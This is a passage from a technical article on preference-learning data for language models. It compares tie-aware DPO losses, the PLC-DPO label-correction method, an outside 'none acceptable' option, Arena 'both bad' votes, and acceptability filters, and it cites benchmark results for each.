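| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Average of 11 benchmarks, 57.2 to 63.4 | Jailbreak resistance, 90.1 to 74.7 |
| D²O on Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness, 1.36 to −4.27 | Helpfulness, −11.86 to −13.17 |
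| Best over high, Open Assistant prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 12.7% to 19.6% | IFEval, 74.3 to 72.1 |
| Easier half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 12.5% to 28.9% | GSM8K, 30.4 to 14.5 |

Some losses in the table are not damage to acceptable behavior. Many PKU-SafeRLHF prompts ask for something harmful, and a model that declines may rightly score lower on helpfulness. The GSM8K drop in the last row came partly from correct answers in the wrong format. Gao and colleagues also point out that mathematical pairs are often difficult, so their filter had removed much of the mathematics. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the GSM8K score back to 28.6.

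Part of the disagreement about chosen responses also comes from measuring different outcomes. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses from low to best, the win rate rose by 10.7 points but the GSM8K score rose by only 1.1. Geng and colleagues, who averaged mostly tests with checkable answers, found little benefit from improving chosen responses beyond the level of the model in training. Better chosen responses may therefore matter more for how an answer reads to a judge than for whether it is correct, although TruthfulQA scores also rose.

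Win rates are also limited evidence of whether responses are acceptable. On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge picks the better of two answers, so the score is relative, like a preference label. A model can win more often because its good answers became more polished, even if it also gives unacceptable answers more often than before.

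## Recording ties and acceptability in the data and the loss

Much of the trouble with both-good and both-bad pairs comes from requiring annotators to name a winner. Developers can instead let annotators declare a tie, reject both responses, or judge each response separately. Each added kind of answer requires a loss that can use it.

### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension that allows ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both extensions into DPO.

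Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α. If m is the margin in favor of response A over response B, then:

Pr(A wins) = σ(m − α)

Pr(B wins) = σ(−m − α)

Pr(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

Davidson wanted the odds between the two wins to stay as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives:

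Pr(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν · e^(−m/2))

Pr(tie) = 2ν · e^(−m/2) · Pr(A wins)

The number ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues used α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that evenly matched responses tie half the time. At a margin of 3, the chance of a tie falls to 11% in the Rao–Kupper model and 30% in Davidson's. With ν = 1, Davidson's formula gives the same probabilities as two people voting independently, each preferring A with probability σ(m/2), where the result is a tie whenever they disagree.

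Both statistical models assume that ties are most common between responses of similar quality. Votes on Chatbot Arena fit this assumption. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of language models with many votes, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs.

The loss for a pair is the negative log probability of its recorded outcome. The table shows how strongly each loss changes the margin, before multiplying by β. Positive numbers widen the margin in favor of A, and negative numbers narrow it.

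| Margin | DPO, A wins | Rao–Kupper, A wins | Davidson, A wins | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

A pair with a tie label has no effect until other training moves the margin, and then it pulls the margin back toward zero.

The drawback of the Rao–Kupper model is that pairs with a recorded winner start with a push of 0.75, 50% more than under DPO. An acceptable response that loses instead of tying is therefore pushed down harder than it would be under DPO.

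A developer can also get much of the benefit with the ordinary DPO loss by entering each tied pair twice, once in each order, so that the labels balance.

### Experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested their losses on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese or French sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions made a clear pair. The two non-identical versions with the closest scores made a tied pair, and ordinary DPO treated the one with the slightly higher score as the winner.

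For summarization, they used Reddit posts with existing human comparisons, which did not mark ties. They trained a model with DPO and, for each post, counted the pair with the smallest margin under that model as tied.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse on all three test sets and kept them closer to the reference model. Models trained on the same data with either tie-aware loss reached about the same peak quality as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

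Measurements on Chinese–English pairs outside the training data give a better reason to keep ties. The table shows the standard deviation of the margins on the tied pairs, with β = 0.1.

| Training | Average margin on tied pairs | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 0.0 | 2.0 |

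Developers often discard close pairs, and Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example. But a model trained only on clear pairs still strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the slightly worse one. Discarding ties removes misleading labels but doesn't teach the model to treat similar responses alike.

TODO, the method by Guo and colleagues, uses the Rao–Kupper model with α = 0.5. This gives two equally good responses a 24% chance of a tie, so a tie is never the most likely of the three outcomes. Guo and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0–30% were ties, where GPT-4 gave both responses the same score. The table shows averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

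| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but its largest lead, 4.8 points, came with no ties in the data. That gain must come from the threshold α, which changes the loss on ordinary wins. Adding ties improved TODO's best average by less than 0.2 points on either model. Ties helped more on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When they made up 17% of the data, TODO's accuracy at predicting the preferred response rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

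A tie button adds almost no work for annotators, because they already read both responses. In datasets with scores, such as UltraFeedback, ties can be identified without further annotation. But a tie does not show whether both responses were good or both were bad. The loss treats two correct names for a capital the same as two equally harmful replies, keeping the relative probability within each pair unchanged. This is appropriate for the correct names, but it does not make either harmful reply less likely.

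Nor do ties cover both-good pairs in which annotators consistently prefer one response, like the two "Canberra" answers.

### Estimating the state of a pair during training

Most existing datasets have no tie labels. In *PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction), Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to infer ties from the model's own margins. The method gives each pair three weights, one each for the label being clean, flipped or tied. "Tied" covers pairs with two good responses, pairs with two bad ones, and pairs for which the model provides no firm evidence.

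The method works in four steps:

1. Compute the usual DPO margin m for the pair.
2. Subtract the running average of recent margins and divide by their spread. Call the result z. A high z means that the model agrees with the label more strongly than it does for most pairs.
3. Convert z into three weights, proportional to a_clean · e^(z/τ₁), a_flip · e^(−z/τ₁) and a_tie · e^(−|z|/τ₂), and scale them to add up to 1. The starting weights a and the temperatures τ are settings.
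4. Mix three losses in those proportions: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied.

Suppose the starting weights are equal and both temperatures are 1. At z = 2, the weights are 96% clean, 2% flipped and 2% tied. At z = −2, the clean and flipped weights swap. At z = 0, where the evidence for a tie is strongest, each weight is one third.

PLC-DPO also has a gate that applies ordinary DPO to a pair when no weight stands out, so with these invented settings, a pair at z = 0 would get the full DPO push. Different starting weights would change the numbers, but the tie weights Cho and colleagues measured were also small, around 0.1.

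Another difficulty is that z = 0 marks an average margin, not a margin of zero. Once training has widened most margins, a pair with a margin near zero has a negative z and looks partly flipped. This doesn't matter when the margin m is positive, because the flipped and tied losses are then identical and both reduce it. They differ only when m is negative, where the flipped loss makes m more negative and the tied loss moves it toward zero.

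Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. They measured win rates against a model trained with DPO on the same data, averaged over three sets of prompts. PLC-DPO won 58.3% of comparisons without added ties and 68.5% with 30% ties. RE-PO, which estimates the reliability of labels but has no tie state, won 46.8% and 51.6%. Part of PLC-DPO's gain may come from the ties making DPO worse. The experiment did not include DPO trained without the equal-score pairs, which is the obvious alternative when scores are available.

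The weights suggest that the tie state itself did only some of the work. A model trained on the unaltered data gave the equal-score pairs these average weights:

| Pairs | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.711 | 0.194 | 0.094 |
| Ordinary | 0.789 | 0.127 | 0.084 |

Most of the weight that shifted away from "clean" went to "flipped". In a separate test on a smaller model and ordinary data, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

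Human disagreement also had a small effect on the tie weight. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous annotators, 0.090 for pairs with split preferences and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The weights increase in the right order, but even when most annotators called a tie, the other two states still account for nine-tenths of the weight.

The more serious risk is that early training on a wrong label widens the margin, which PLC-DPO later treats as evidence that the label is clean. To limit this, training starts with ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. Lengthening this initial phase from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate on noisy data from 71.0% to 73.6%.

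In that noisy data, 20% of the labels were reversed. PLC-DPO gave the reversed pairs an average flipped weight of 0.47 and the others 0.20. There were four times as many of the others, so they received about 62% of all the flipped weight. Some of these other pairs may have been mislabeled already, since a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in clean data. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still go wrong when the trained model and the reference model share a systematic error. A shared bias toward long answers would be one such error.

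PLC-DPO requires no annotation and took no longer to run than DPO. Like tie labels, and for the same reason, it doesn't solve the problem of pairs in which both responses are bad. It also misses pairs in which both responses are good but one is consistently preferred, because the model learns the preference easily and the label looks clean.

### An option to reject both responses

To learn which responses are acceptable, developers need annotators to judge acceptability. Rho and Lee propose letting annotators choose "none of these is acceptable". They borrow the idea from economics, where models of consumer choice include an outside option, such as buying nothing.

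Every prompt x has a threshold C(x), which can be strict for a factual question and lenient for a poem. The reward R of a response is its value minus that threshold, so rejecting everything has a reward of zero. For two responses, the choice probabilities are:

Pr(choose y₁) = e^(R₁) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Pr(choose none) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The extra option separates the three pairs of rewards from the earlier example, which comparisons alone could not tell apart.

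| Rewards | First response chosen | Second response chosen | Neither chosen | First response's share when someone picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 88% |
| 1 and −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| −1 and −3 | 26% | 4% | 71% | 88% |

The reward is now the log odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything, which choice data can measure directly. In the top row, the reward model can learn that the response that usually loses is acceptable.

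When an annotator uses the option to reject both responses, the data records that both are bad. When the annotator picks a winner, the loser may be good or bad, and only the pattern across many similar responses can show which. A single choice of winner therefore does not distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair with one good and one bad.

Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small scale with simulated annotators. A 270-million-parameter model wrote movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them from −1 to 1, with anything above zero counting as acceptable. Random noise then influenced the annotators' choices. By the formula above, they would choose "none" only 58% of the time even when both responses had the lowest possible score, so the labels were very noisy.

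They then used the reward model to pick the best of several responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With one response per prompt, 104 unacceptable reviews passed. With 32, 210 passed, because picking the highest score tends to select responses that the model scores too high. Sampling in two batches of 16, and raising the passing score as the number of samples grew, reduced the number to 63. Average quality barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment only tested choosing among finished responses, not whether the option protects acceptable losers during training.

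Using the outside option in DPO would take more work. Guo and colleagues point out that their tie model suits DPO because it needs only the difference between two rewards, where the term β log Z(x) cancels. The outside option compares a response with no response, so that term remains. Training a separate reward model is the simplest approach.

A "none" option, like a tie button, gives annotators nothing more to read. Some developers already collect these answers but discard them. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference offered annotators the label "Neither response is valid" but used it only to exclude samples. Removing such records shifts the zero point of the reward scale. If a developer kept every winner but only half of the "none" choices, all rewards would rise by log 2, or 0.69, and some unacceptable responses would appear acceptable.

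### "Both bad" votes on Arena

Arena already lets users vote for a tie or for "both bad". Fradkin and colleagues model its votes as choices among response A, response B and "both bad". They let the value of a response depend on its accuracy and style, the model that wrote it and the user's tastes, and the value of "both bad" depend on three scores that summarize the prompt.

Each Arena prompt has only one vote, which is too few to estimate a separate threshold for every prompt, so the threshold depends on three prompt scores instead. Raising the first score by one standard deviation increases the value of "both bad" by 0.15, which multiplies the odds of rejecting both responses over choosing a given one by about 1.16. That score is highest for prompts whose winning answers are long and heavily formatted. Two prompts with the same three scores share a threshold, even if one needs a more careful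 answer.

They count a tie as half a choice of each response. This makes a tie informative about acceptability, because it raises both responses relative to "both bad". But users must have had both a tie button and a "both bad" button. If they had only a tie button, a tie between two bad responses would raise those too.

Users still don't vote "both bad" on many pairs of inaccurate answers. In the estimated model, an answer with an accuracy score of 2 out of 10 is worth 1.9 less to the average user than a perfect answer with the same style. If two perfect answers were each worth 1.5 more than rejecting both, that user would vote "both bad" 10% of the time. If both answers scored 2 instead, the user would still do so only 43% of the time. An estimated 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. The votes therefore measure dissatisfaction, and a developer who wants to measure correctness needs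 a different label.

Fradkin and colleagues use their model to choose which language model should answer a request, not to train one. In training data, four buttons would separate many of the both-good and both-bad pairs that a single tie button merges, but they would not identify both-good pairs in which the rater picked a winner.

### Testing reward models on equally valid answers

Standard tests of reward models have the same gap as the data. They present one right response and ask whether it gets the highest score, which says nothing about how the model treats several right ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a part called Ties for prompts with more than one valid answer. The score rewards two things:

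- Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
- The gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a city in Australia, and a reward model gives Sydney 3.0, Perth 2.6 and Auckland 1.0. These scores meet both conditions. If Perth scored 1.2 instead, both Australian cities would still rank above Auckland, but Sydney's lead over Perth would be larger than Perth's lead over Auckland. Training against those scores would do more to replace Perth with Sydney than to replace Auckland with Perth. The benchmark's stated purpose for the condition on score gaps is to keep the signal for correctness stronger than the signal that reduces variety.

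Passing the test does not prove that a reward model can distinguish acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Subtracting 5 from all three scores would make them all negative without affecting whether either condition is met. A test of the outside option would also have to check the sign of each score.

The benchmark has 1,865 samples in six categories, one of which is Ties, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes Ties because it does not fit an evaluation with one winner, which leaves 1,763 samples. Ties therefore has 102 samples, about 5% of the total, but makes up a sixth of the benchmark's overall score.

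### A separate verdict on each response

Labeling each response as acceptable or not gives the most information but takes the most work. Safety classifiers make this labeling easy for harmlessness, and developers mostly use the labels to filter data.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train a short learned prefix that makes an existing model behave more safely. In each training pair, the winner is a safer model's response and the loser is the original model's. One filter drops a pair if the winner's risk score is above a fixed limit, so that the model is never trained to prefer the less harmful of two harmful responses. Another requires a minimum difference in risk between the two responses. For harmful requests, they keep a pair only if Llama Guard 3 classifies the winner as safe and the loser as unsafe.

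Kumar and colleagues audited two datasets and found the shares of safe and unsafe responses in each. The table applies these filters to those shares to show how much difference the filters would make.

| Dataset | Pairs left if the winner must be safe | Share of those that are both-good | Pairs left if the loser must also be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| Helpful and Harmless, single-turn | 93% | 91% | 8% |

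Checking only whether the winner is acceptable removes the both-bad pairs but keeps all the both-good pairs, whether or not they are ordered correctly. In Anthropic's data, nine in ten of the remaining negative examples would still be harmless. Checking both responses removes the both-good pairs too, but it discards 84–92% of the data, and the remaining pairs may be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a model may learn crude refusals or formats and miss subtler matters such as truthfulness.

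Verdicts can also determine which comparison to use. As a baseline on PKU-SafeRLHF, Liang and colleagues trained on the helpfulness preference when both responses were safe and on the harmlessness preference otherwise. GPT-4o rated the resulting Llama-3.1-8B model 6.5 for harmlessness, compared with 8.4 for Safe RLHF and 8.0 for their own method. The baseline rule keeps both-bad pairs, which the audit found to be the large majority, so most winners were probably harmful. These results do not include ordinary DPO, so they do not show whether the rule was better than ignoring the verdicts.

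When people have to give the verdicts, checking the loser first reduces their work. If the judge who compared the responses was reliable, an acceptable loser means the winner is acceptable too, so the pair needs only one verdict. At π = 0.7, checking the loser first takes about 151 verdicts per 100 pairs, while checking the winner first takes 191. But if the judge has a flip rate of 0.2, about 8 of the 100 pairs would have an acceptable loser and an unacceptable winner, and checking only the loser would wrongly record them as both-good.

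### Choosing a treatment for three pairs

Suppose a developer has verdicts on both responses in the three pairs used as examples at the start, and trains with β = 0.1.

In the both-good pair, "Canberra" with a sentence of history beat "Canberra" alone. The developer can relabel this as a tie. The pair then has no effect at first, but later it limits how far other training can change the two answers' relative probability. A soft label of 60% might seem to express a mild preference for the history, but its best margin is 0.41, which multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the short one's by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the developer prefers the history only slightly, a tie is closer to what they want. Because a tie controls only the margin, the developer should also check that correct answers as a whole do not become less common.

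In the mixed pair, the annotator preferred the warning about toxic gas to the advice to mix bleach and ammonia. Ordinary DPO is appropriate here because the rejected response is one to avoid. If the annotator had picked the dangerous advice by accident, the developer could spot the error from the verdicts and swap the labels without estimating a flip rate.

In the both-bad pair, 406 beat 48 as the answer to 17 × 24. A tie label would leave the relative likelihood of the two wrong answers unchanged, whereas DPO would favor 406. The developer can sample more answers and look for 408. If the model is right 30% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four more attempts is correct. The correct answer then replaces the old winner and makes two mixed pairs, 408 over 406 and 408 over 48. If no attempt is correct, keeping 406 over 48 is a reasonable risk in arithmetic, where training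 on less wrong answers has sometimes helped. If both replies are harmful, a newly written safe response is the better winner, and if the model cannot produce one, the developer should leave the pair out.
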